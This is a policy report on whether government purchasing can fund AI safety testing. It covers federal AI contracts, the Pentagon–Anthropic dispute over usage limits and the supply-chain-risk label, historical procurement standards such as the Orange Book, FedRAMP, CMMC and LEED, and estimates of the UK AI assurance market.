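| $400 million | The OpenAI and Anthropic ceilings, if the department spent both in full within one year | 0.4% |
| $2 billion to $3.3 billion | Estimates of all federal AI spending in fiscal 2022 | 2% to 3.3% |
| $10 billion | A high guess at federal AI spending now | 10% |

The last two rows greatly overstate the government's share because they assume that OpenAI and Anthropic receive all the money. ChatGPT was not on sale for most of 2022, and much of the spending went to integrators. The true share today is probably no more than a few percent.

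A safety measure that cost developers 1% of their revenue would cost OpenAI and Anthropic together $1 billion a year, more than the ceilings of all four Pentagon contracts combined. No federal contract signed so far would pay for such a measure, so a developer would adopt it only for other reasons.

The government has much more bargaining power over an integrator that depends on federal contracts than over the model's developer. Such an integrator will sign almost any clause it can comply with, but it knows less about the model than the developer, which holds the evidence.

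### AI for a dollar or less

In August 2025 GSA announced that each agency could get ChatGPT for a year for $1. Anthropic offered Claude at the same price that month, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47. In September xAI agreed to supply Grok for $0.42.

The ChatGPT and Claude offers should have run out in August 2026. Google's was due to last through 2026, and xAI's runs until March 2027. It is unclear what agencies now pay for ChatGPT and Claude.

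A product this cheap brings in almost no contract revenue to fund assurance. Suppose an agency paid $20 a month for each of 50,000 employees to use a chatbot. It would pay $12 million a year, and if the vendor spent 1% of that on testing the agency's own uses, testers would receive $120,000. At $1 per agency, 1% is one cent. The vendor may still test its model thoroughly, but it will fund that work with revenue from commercial customers and will tend to test what those customers care about.

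The agency could spend part of the $12 million it saved on its own tester. This would be a good use of the discount, but someone has to budget for the testing, and they have little reason to do so when the tool is nearly free.

Vendors probably value these sales mainly as introductory offers. Once staff have built their work around one chatbot, the agency will be reluctant to switch when the price rises. A federal customer may also reassure banks, hospitals and foreign governments, and a vendor has an interest in being useful to the people who might regulate it. So refusing an agency's terms can hurt a vendor even when the price is a dollar. The agency is best placed to ask for testing before its staff start using the product, because after a year of use the vendor has more bargaining power.

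### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

The government's most forceful use of its power over a developer has been to get limits removed. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a separate version for national security work. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance. The department and the cloud companies that host Claude tested each new model before approving it.

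Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

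Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each limit. The company did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, it argued that legislators had not written existing law with AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also said that giving up the limits would betray the company's founding purpose.

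The department objected to a supplier having a say in military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also accused Anthropic of demanding an approval role in operations and of becoming more hostile in the press.

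The evidence for these charges was mixed. Michael based the claim about an approval role on a December 2025 meeting. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in an operation. But Amodei had told the department before it acted that the company had no objection to that use.

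### From ultimatum to blacklist

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its usage limits. Lin observed that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

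Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed in early March.

Within days, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the Treasury ended its use of Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

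Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", though it was suing over its losses and so had a reason to estimate high. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times that annual amount. The government's power came mainly from the many companies that sell to it and also buy from Anthropic.

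The government also needed Anthropic's product. On March 4, the day after the formal designation was dated, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two laws. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for the company in August. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the department, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The Civil Rights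 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the second case up to November.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A defense procurement statute, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on March 26 | Refused on April 8 to suspend the designation |
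| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the department, by two votes to one, September 25 |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | To get a contract term it considered essential |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to object beforehand | Yes, Anthropic had prompt notice and a chance to contest |

In California, the department stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the military has deployed it. The department also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic not to tamper with a future version. Lin found that this distrust arose from the company's public statements.

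The D.C. Circuit's majority gave the department's judgement more weight. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case in the California record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the act's definition of a supply chain risk.

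Testing can't fully rule out secret alterations or hidden objectives in any vendor's model. On those questions, a buyer relies on its trust in the company. A vendor with an excellent testing record can still lose that trust in a public dispute.

For now, the September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. The California ruling protects Anthropic from the wider measures, including the order to all agencies and the ban on commercial dealings. The government has conceded that the section 3252 designation is narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Government lawyers told the California court that defense contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

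On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this one too.

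### The companies that accepted

In May 2026, while the lawsuits continued, the department signed agreements with eight other companies to allow "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. The agreements support Hegseth's claim that he had other suppliers, and they make it easier for the department to do without Anthropic. It is unclear how much the department will spend under them.

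A company that accepts that phrase may still keep some safeguards. OpenAI's Pentagon deal, announced in February within hours of the break with Anthropic, reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he was criticising a direct competitor, and an outsider cannot judge the claim without seeing the contract and testing the system.

### Who should decide what the military may do with AI?

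Agencies can use their purchasing power to remove safeguards as well as add them. The Pentagon tried to do this, and so did GSA, whose first draft of an AI clause would have allowed "any lawful Government purpose." GSA later narrowed the clause.

There is a good democratic argument for the department's position. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace the chief executive of an AI company. The D.C. Circuit majority held that balancing the risks of a new military technology is a job for the president and the defense secretary. Another, more practical concern is that a supplier might dispute a use at a critical moment. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, argues that the California court gave this uncertainty too little weight. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government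 and decline its business.

That concession matters because Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that the department could choose any vendor. The democratic argument fully justifies buying elsewhere, but it is a much weaker justification for forbidding a defense contractor to use Claude for its payroll.

The opposing argument is that such penalties discourage safety work. A developer might consider a $5 million study of whether its model can tell soldiers from civilians in drone footage. If the model does badly, the developer should prohibit that use. But if the prohibition could cost the company billions, its managers may prefer not to run the study. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in its request for a rehearing, saying that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's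 *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Trade associations of government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

This prediction is plausible, but so far it is based on stated fears, and nobody has shown that a developer has cut its safety research because of the dispute. A developer could also run the study, give the department the results and let officials decide. That would keep most of the study's value if the department has people who can act on the results. However, Hegseth has halved the staff of its independent testing office.

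The two sides were partly answering different questions. It is for elected officials and the courts to decide whether the military may use an autonomous weapon, and for testers to determine whether Claude can operate one reliably. A contract could allow every lawful use and still require the model to pass an agreed test before the military relies on it for a new kind of lethal decision. The department would keep its authority, and someone would have to pay for the test. Such a contract would not have resolved the disagreement over surveillance, because Anthropic's main concern there was that the law was out of date.

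### Other sources of power

Vendors value access to classified work for more than the revenue it brings. Anthropic underwent 18 months of vetting, which suggests that a developer will accept a demanding process to reach customers it could not otherwise serve. Vendors may also value the prestige, if private customers treat a clearance as a sign of good security. Access and prestige both let an agency ask for somewhat more than its payments would justify. They help most with security requirements, where the government's approval matters, and less with something like the accuracy of a benefits chatbot.

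Agencies can also gain power by buying jointly. If a safety feature would cost a developer $30 million to add to its main product, and the developer earns a 10% profit on government sales, it needs $300 million of those sales to cover the cost. An agency that spends $40 million can't get the feature alone, but ten such agencies that insist on it together can. GSA's Schedule already gives the federal government a way to do this, and states or allied governments could adopt the same terms.

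The drawback of central power is that a government that can insist on one safety standard everywhere can also remove it. On February 27, a single post from the president led agencies across the government, including some with no military role, to start dropping a supplier.

Several proposals would tie contracts to safety measures. The Banks-Gillibrand bill would make security reporting a condition of the largest defense deals, California's governor has asked for new vendor attestations, and Hickok wants independent evaluation of the models agencies buy. None of these would make the government a bigger customer. Developers are more likely to accept a condition if the agency also pays for the work, since they then give up little by agreeing.

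If the September ruling stands, a future defense secretary might also try to exclude a developer for protecting its model weights poorly. Executives would take that threat seriously, given what Anthropic stood to lose, but they could do little to prepare for a label that depends on whether an official trusts their company. They could prepare for a published standard by hiring engineers and testers.

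## Earlier cases: secure computers, cloud certification and green buildings

Public buyers have several times published a standard and refused to buy anything that did not meet it. The Pentagon did this for secure computers in the 1980s, the federal government later did it for cloud services and defense contractors' networks, and some California cities did it for their own new buildings. All these requirements led to spending, but only the green building rules have been shown in a careful study to change what private customers bought.

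### The Orange Book

By 1970 the US military wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, carried mostly unclassified cargo but occasionally had to classify a mission, and didn't want a separate computer for those flights. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) reports that an expert panel had just told the Pentagon that existing technology couldn't keep secrets safe on a shared computer. The panel also expected ordinary commercial software to lack the necessary protection.

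The Pentagon first paid researchers to design secure systems. A research plan from 1972 assumed that the government would then write a specification and suppliers would build to it. Lipner finds it surprising that the plan did not discuss the commercial computer industry, which treated the government's wishes as only one influence on its products. By 1976 the funding for the most ambitious project, a secure version of a Honeywell system, had collapsed.

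In the late 1970s Steve Walker, an official in the defense secretary's office, changed the strategy so that the government would publish criteria, computer companies would design their own products to meet them, and government experts would evaluate the results. Companies disliked this less than building to a government specification. An evaluation centre opened at the National Security Agency in 1981 and published the criteria, in an orange cover, in 1983.

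The Orange Book had seven classes. The descriptions of the top four draw on a summary titled *The Orange Book*.

| Class | What the product needed |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing (the product had failed to reach a higher class) |
| C1 | Passwords, and a way for users to decide who could read their files |
| C2 | A log of what each individual user did |
| B1 | Labels such as "Secret" on stored data, which the system enforced |
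| B2 | Labels on everything, and a login channel that a fake screen could not imitate |
| B3 | Protection against covert channels, which are hidden ways of leaking data between users |
| A1 | A formal, mathematical specification of the design |

Each class included the requirements of the classes below it. A1 added almost no features to B3, so the buyer was paying for stronger evidence that the existing features worked.

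Government evaluators checked products free of charge. Vendors paid for the engineering, the documents and the staff who answered the evaluators' questions. This kept the evaluators independent, but it meant that no private testing industry developed around the early evaluations and that the size of the government's staff limited how many products could get through.

Evaluations often took years. Microsoft released Windows NT 3.5 in September 1994 but didn't receive a C2 rating for it until July 1995, when the company was already selling version 3.51. The rating covered only a computer with no network connection. Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* notes that the seven classes were explicitly for standalone machines, which most offices were moving away from.

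Buyers did not consistently enforce their requirements either. A 1987 national policy gave agencies five years to reach C2, under the slogan "C2 by '92", but agencies could waive the requirement or accept a product whose evaluation was unfinished. A company that had spent years earning its rating could therefore lose a sale to one that had not, and its managers would take this into account when planning the next product.

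The high classes did worst. Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, started work on an A1 system for its VAX computers in 1981. It cancelled the system in 1990, while customers were trying it out, because too few seemed likely to buy it. Lipner led the project, so he has some reason to blame the market, but his explanation is plausible. A bank had little use for a system that kept Secret files from people with lower clearances, and the work on formal proofs delayed features that a bank did want.

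Lipner concludes that both the government and vendors invested heavily in the criteria and then largely abandoned them. An international scheme, the Common Criteria, eventually replaced them. Features like those in C2, such as individual logins and activity logs, still became normal in commercial operating systems. The Pentagon's contribution to this is hard to determine because private customers wanted those features too.

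### FedRAMP and cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011, moved the checking to private firms. A company that wants to hold federal data on its cloud service normally hires one of roughly 40 accredited assessors to test its security controls. A government official reviews the report and authorises the service. Other agencies can then reuse the report, so the vendor should not have to pay for a new assessment with every sale.

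This created a paid assessment industry and a growing list of authorised services. GAO reported in 2019 that authorisations had risen from 390 to 926 in about two years. But 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use the programme, and one was using 90 cloud services that lacked FedRAMP authorisation, so vendors were paying for a certificate that some of their federal customers did not insist on.

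The process commonly took a year or more, and in 2024 GAO reported cost estimates ranging from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. In 2025 GSA started FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks. That should reduce the delay and the assessors' work.

Large cloud companies often sell a separate government edition, so private customers get only part of the benefit.

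### How defense contractors got outside assessors, and lost them

Defense contractors have had to protect sensitive but unclassified information under a detailed federal standard since 2017. For years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own assurances that they complied. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten violating the standard.

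The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check compliance with its existing rules. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the program's three levels. Level 1 has 15 requirements, and companies assess themselves every year. Level 2 has 110, and companies whose sensitive information relates to defense need an outside assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24, which government staff check.

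The department planned to introduce CMMC over three years:

- From November 10, 2025, contracts could require self-assessments.
- From November 10, 2026, many contractors at Level 2 would need an outside assessor.
- From November 2027, government staff would begin Level 3 assessments.
- From November 2028, the rules would apply to all covered contracts.

A market appeared well before the second date. By December 2025 the programme's accreditation body had authorised 92 assessment organisations, and 633 people had qualified as assessors. According to GAO, 46 companies had approval to train them, and the body's online marketplace listed more than 5,300 organisations and individuals. This is good evidence that private firms will hire and train people for work that a government has only promised to require.

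There were still few assessments. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* reports 896 final and 36 conditional certificates in February 2026. At $31,000 each, the Pentagon's estimate of what a small firm pays its assessor, those 932 certificates would have brought assessors about $29 million.

Estimates of what a small contractor would spend vary greatly, mainly because they cover different things. The consultant in the table is Trey Hodgkins, who spoke to Executive Gov. The two highest figures are upper estimates from a Small Business Administration news release (SBA, 2026).

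| Estimate | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $31,000 | Pentagon | The outside assessor's fee |
| $102,000 | Pentagon | The fee, plus the firm's own preparation and staff time |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | Hodgkins | The assessment and a consultant, at $50,000 to $100,000 each |
| $388,600 | SBA | All compliance costs, with self-assessment |
| $593,800 | SBA | All compliance costs, with an outside assessor |

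About two-thirds of SBA's highest figure would remain if a firm assessed itself. CSIS points out that critics often blame the assessment for the cost of the security controls, which contractors should have had since 2017. This is encouraging in one respect for a testing requirement, because the prospect of an outside check apparently got many firms to spend money that the old rule had failed to make them spend.

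But small firms had to pay for assessments early. The Pentagon would not promise to reimburse them, so a company with fixed-price contracts had to build the cost into its bids. A company seeking its first contract had to pay before it could compete. Large contractors added to the burden by demanding Level 2 from subcontractors that had no access to sensitive information, in case they needed it later.

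There were also too few assessors. The Pentagon expected roughly 80,000 firms to need an outside assessment (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). Each assessment takes one to three weeks, according to *CMMC Level 2 Assessment Bottleneck*, a blog post by the vendor Infonaligy. If each firm needed three assessors for two weeks, the 633 assessors could handle about 5,300 firms a year. They would need 15 years to get through all 80,000, but certificates expire after three years.

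Government buyers were not ready either. The programme office wanted about 113,000 purchasing staff to take an introductory online course within a year of the launch, but only 267 had taken it by September 2025.

### The 2026 suspension

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended outside assessments, four months before they were to become common. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" that were driving innovative companies out of defense work. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also said there were too few assessors to meet the deadline.

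Under a memo described in Cohen Seglias' *The Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, officials must also remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from signed contracts no later than the next option or scheduled administrative change. Contractors must still meet the security standard, but they again assess themselves, with occasional government checks.

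Davies later said that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments and over half supported the pause. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that assessors asked how the department would now prove that contractors were following the rules. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the Pentagon, argued against loosening the standard.

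The comments only partly supported the department's explanation. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of press reports, says internal summaries covered 997 responses. Many respondents complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information to protect. Some also mentioned assessors' fees. If most of the expense comes from the controls, removing the assessor saves a firm much less than the department implied, unless the firm also skips the controls.

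In October a Pentagon task force outlined options for short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). These included clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work under other security programmes and a narrower restart of outside assessments. The department had approved none of them by the end of that month.

A firm that trained assessors in 2025 therefore lost its main source of customers through an official announcement, without any change in the law. Companies considering AI testing will have noticed, and they have a direct interest because Congress told the Pentagon to build on CMMC when it writes security rules for AI contractors.

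### Are certified suppliers more secure?

Nobody appears to have compared break-ins at contractors with a CMMC certificate to break-ins at similar contractors without one. The comparison would be difficult because the first firms to get certified were probably the best prepared.

Harper quotes Davies as saying "Compliance doesn't equal security". Davies argues that an assessment records one moment, while attackers keep changing their methods, and that CMMC ignored the machinery on factory floors. This is a reasonable criticism of what the programme measured, but it is the opinion of the official who suspended it. It also doesn't show that self-assessment is better, since a self-assessment records one moment too.

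The quality of the assessors is also in doubt. An assessment organisation had to meet 12 requirements before it could work, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025). Its audit found that the department had not effectively checked whether organisations met them, as reported in Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). Authorisation was therefore weak evidence of an assessor's competence, although the finding does not show that the assessors were incompetent.

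The most favourable evidence comes from Britain, which has required a simpler certificate called Cyber Essentials for some government contracts since 2014. The British government reports that organisations with its five basic controls make 92% fewer claims on cyber insurance. Careful organisations are more likely to adopt the controls, so the certificate surely accounts for less than the full 92%. But the gap is large, which suggests that checking a few basic controls may do more good than one would expect from its modest cost.

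### What happens to a contractor that lies

With outside assessments suspended, the main legal threat to a careless defense contractor is the False Claims Act. The government can recover up to three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, even if the company was only reckless about the truth. An employee or consultant can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the proceeds, so the government does not have to discover every false claim itself.

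In January 2021 MorseCorp, a Massachusetts defense contractor, told the Pentagon that its security score was 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that the true score was −142. MorseCorp corrected the figure only in June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. Larger cybersecurity settlements include $9 million from Aerojet Rocketdyne in 2022 and $8.4 million from Raytheon and Nightwing in 2025.

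Pacific CMMC Intelligence, a compliance vendor, puts all cybersecurity settlements under the act at $52 million for the last fiscal year. That averages $650 for each of the 80,000 contractors that were expected to need outside assessments, far less than the $102,000 the Pentagon estimated a small firm would spend on one. The average understates the threat, since one settlement can ruin a small company. But a manager who thinks the company is unlikely to be caught could still take the risk.

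The act also punishes contractors for lying about their security, not for having poor security. MorseCorp was legally vulnerable because it had reported a number that others could check. An AI vendor that reported 960 correct answers when its own test found 900 would face a similar risk. It would be much harder to prove that a vendor had lied about making "reasonable efforts" at factual answers, which is the standard in GSA's clause.

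### Green buildings in California

LEED is a certification program for buildings, run by the US Green Building Council, a non-profit. A building earns points for measures such as saving energy and water, and is certified if it earns enough. Independent reviewers check the application at the owner's expense. Architects and builders can also pass an exam to become LEED accredited professionals.

During the 2000s, some Californian cities required new public buildings, but not private ones, to meet the LEED standard. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) asked whether private developers in those cities also became more likely to use LEED.

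Simcoe and Toffel matched cities that had a policy with similar cities that did not, and followed them over time. They needed a comparison group because green building was becoming more popular everywhere, and they chose similar cities because cities that adopt such policies probably have more environmentally minded residents. They also used instrumental variables, a technique meant to isolate changes that local enthusiasm for green buildings cannot explain.

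Suppose private developers in each of two similar cities start 10 LEED projects before either city has a policy. One city then adopts a policy, and over the next few years developers start 30 projects there and 20 in the other city. The comparison treats the second city's increase of 10 as the general trend and attributes the remaining 10 of the first city's 20 extra projects to the policy.

The study found that the policies increased private use of LEED and led local suppliers to invest in green building skills. BD+C's *Government policies help accelerate adoption of green building*, a trade magazine's account, describes a rise in the number of local architects, contractors and other professionals seeking accreditation. Supporters of AI procurement rules hope for the same two effects on private use and supplier investment.

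Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public purchasing helped because the standard depended on several groups investing at once. An architect has little reason to study for the LEED exam if no client asks for certification, and a developer will hesitate to ask for it if no local architect knows how to do it. When a city orders a certified library, it gives the architect a client, and the next private developer can then hire someone with experience.

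This mechanism doesn't depend on the city being the largest customer, which matters for AI because the government supplies only a small part of developers' revenue. A few public orders might be enough to train the first testers. But the method cannot completely rule out other differences between the cities as the cause, and the results come from one state and one standard.

More certificates also do not guarantee better buildings. Newsham, Mancini and Birt (2009) found that measured energy use per square metre was on average 18% to 39% lower in LEED buildings than in comparable conventional ones, although about a third of the LEED buildings used more. Certification depended mostly on a building's design, but energy use also depends on occupants' behaviour, such as leaving the heating on.

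### The cases compared

| | Orange Book | FedRAMP | CMMC | Green building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A security rating for computers | A security review before a cloud service holds federal data | Proof that a contractor protects sensitive information | A LEED certificate for new public buildings |
| Who checked | Government evaluators | Accredited private firms, then officials | Contractors themselves; private firms until the suspension | Independent reviewers |
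| Who paid | Government for the evaluation, vendors for the rest | Mostly vendors | Contractors, who could try to raise their prices | The city for public buildings, developers for private ones |
| Market that appeared | Few sales of highly rated products | An assessment industry and hundreds of authorised services | 92 assessment organisations, then a suspension | More accredited professionals and private LEED projects |
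| What improved | Perhaps basic security features | Documented controls; effect on break-ins unclear | Spending on controls; effect on break-ins unclear | Lower energy use on average, with many exceptions |

### Conditions for success, and how AI measures up

Four cases are too few to show which differences between them mattered, but they suggest five conditions that make a purchasing requirement more likely to create lasting safety work.

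Assessors and architects invest in training when they expect a standard to last for years. LEED gave architects that confidence, but the Pentagon's suspension of CMMC undermined it for assessors. A standard can also become outdated if it doesn't change. The Orange Book's classes suited computers without networks, and CMMC still uses a version of its security standard that NIST replaced in May 2024.

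Government requirements for AI have not been stable. OMB's red-teaming terms applied to most purchases for 11 days, and GSA's clause went through three versions in about seven months. One way to keep requirements stable without making them obsolete could be to fix the testing procedure and change only the test questions.

An assessment requirement needs enough assessors. Without them, vendors can't get assessed, and officials have a good excuse to drop the requirement. CMMC has 633 assessors, but the United States has no national list of accredited AI testers, and California is still working out standards for its own auditors. The same number of testers could probably cover more products in AI, because software can put 1,000 questions to a chatbot overnight, while a CMMC assessor has to interview employees and inspect records at each company. People would still have to write the questions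 and judge difficult answers.

Waivers should be few, because exceptions do the most harm to companies that have already paid to comply. Agencies rarely use formal waivers for AI, but they can avoid the same duties by deciding that a use is not high-impact. A requirement that phases in slowly might need fewer exceptions. GAO made a related criticism of CMMC, whose managers had planned to rely on waivers if outside capacity fell short.

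The ten contractors that failed the inspector general's review already had a legal duty to comply, but they were unlikely to be caught. A severe penalty is not always necessary, since private developers used LEED green building certification voluntarily. The threat of a penalty matters more where private customers do not care about the certificate. AI vendors already face the False Claims Act and could lose contracts, but many of their promises are too vague for either threat to be credible.

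The most important condition seems to be that private customers value the same certificate, because their demand lets the market survive a change of government policy. A developer could advertise a LEED certificate to tenants, while a computer maker had almost no buyers outside the military for an A1-rated system.

AI is better placed than the Orange Book was, because banks and hospitals buy the same models as federal agencies and also worry about leaked records and wrong answers. But AI lacks a widely recognised certificate for how a model behaves. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers only how an organisation manages AI.

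How well the condition holds also depends on the safety property. A test of whether a chatbot leaks customers' records resembles C2, because many private buyers would pay for the result. Evidence that a model has no hidden objectives is closer to A1, because it would take years of difficult research and a bank satisfied with the chatbot's ordinary answers may see no reason to pay for it.

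## How much paying demand has appeared so far

The most detailed official figures on the AI assurance industry come from Britain. In DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the consultancy Frontier Economics estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance goods and services in the UK. Together they employ 12,572 people and generate about £1.01 billion in gross value added (GVA).

Gross value added (GVA) is the value of what a firm produces minus the cost of the goods and services it buys to produce it. If a testing firm charges its clients £1 million and spends £300,000 on cloud computing and subcontractors, its GVA is £700,000. The firms' revenue from assurance is therefore higher than £1.01 billion. But the £1.01 billion covers work for all kinds of customers, and public bodies may account for only a small part of it.

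### Who the 524 firms are

The total consists of 84 specialised companies, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 in-house adopters. The specialised companies offer assurance as part of their core business, while the in-house adopters presumably do their own checks on the AI they use. DSIT left out charities, universities and research institutes because they do not provide commercial services.

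The 84 specialised companies most closely resemble the independent testers that a benefits agency might hire. They contribute about £360 million of gross value added, or £4.3 million each on average, although most are small. Much of the rest of the £1.01 billion total probably comes from AI developers, since specialised firms and developers together employ 96% of the assurance workforce. The total therefore depends heavily on how much of a developer's ordinary testing counts as assurance.

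A comparison with the whole AI industry suggests the definition is broad. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, British AI companies employed 64,539 people in 2023. If everyone in the assurance count worked for one of those companies, about one AI worker in five would have been doing assurance, which seems high. The two studies define their sectors differently, so this is only a rough check.

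The rise in the number of specialised companies may also overstate the market's growth. An official study in 2023 found 17, and DSIT takes the increase to 84 as evidence that the market has grown significantly. Some of the increase could be because Frontier Economics searched more thoroughly or defined the category more broadly.

The figures are older than their publication date suggests. The contract for the market study, listed on Contracts Finder (2023), was worth £159,725 and ran from November 2023 to March 2024. The consultants' report dates from May 2024, several months before OMB issued its first memorandum devoted to buying AI, so their estimate can't include demand created by that memorandum or its successors. The estimate could serve as a baseline for later growth, but DSIT does not appear to have repeated the count. In June 2026 techUK was still quoting the 2024 value of the market.

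### Projections and potential spending

British officials also publish figures for what the market might become, which people sometimes quote alongside the estimate of its present size.

| Figure | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| £1.01 billion | GVA of all 524 firms | Estimate from early 2024 |
| £360 million | GVA of the 84 specialised firms | Estimate from early 2024 |
| £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion | Gap between the market's turnover and what customers might spend | Estimate of potential |
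| £6.53 billion | GVA in 2035 if recent growth continues | Projection |
| £18.8 billion | GVA in 2035 if the UK overcomes barriers to adopting AI | Projection |

The £6.53 billion projection for 2035 extends the growth of the previous five years and implies growth of about 18.5% a year from 2024. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* says the market could reach this size "even if many of the current market barriers persist". The minister's foreword to the DSIT study makes the figure sound more conditional, saying the market could move beyond it "if action is taken".

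A year later the government projected a market of £18.8 billion in 2035, nearly three times its earlier projection, although its estimate of the market's present size had not changed. Reaching that figure would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Ministers also described the figure inconsistently, as "over" £18.8 billion in the roadmap's foreword and "as much as" £18.8 billion in the statement in UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025).

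The gap between turnover and potential spending is no better as a measure of demand, because the highest estimate is almost five times the lowest and it describes money that customers have not spent. A company can want independent tests but decide they cost too much.

Frontier Economics blames the shortfall on four barriers: customers can't judge quality, the benefits of assurance spread to people who don't pay for it, the future of AI is uncertain, and companies fail to coordinate. A purchasing requirement could help with coordination. A testing firm may be waiting for customers before it hires, while potential customers wait for a credible testing firm. If an agency promises to buy 20 tests, the firm has a reason to hire.

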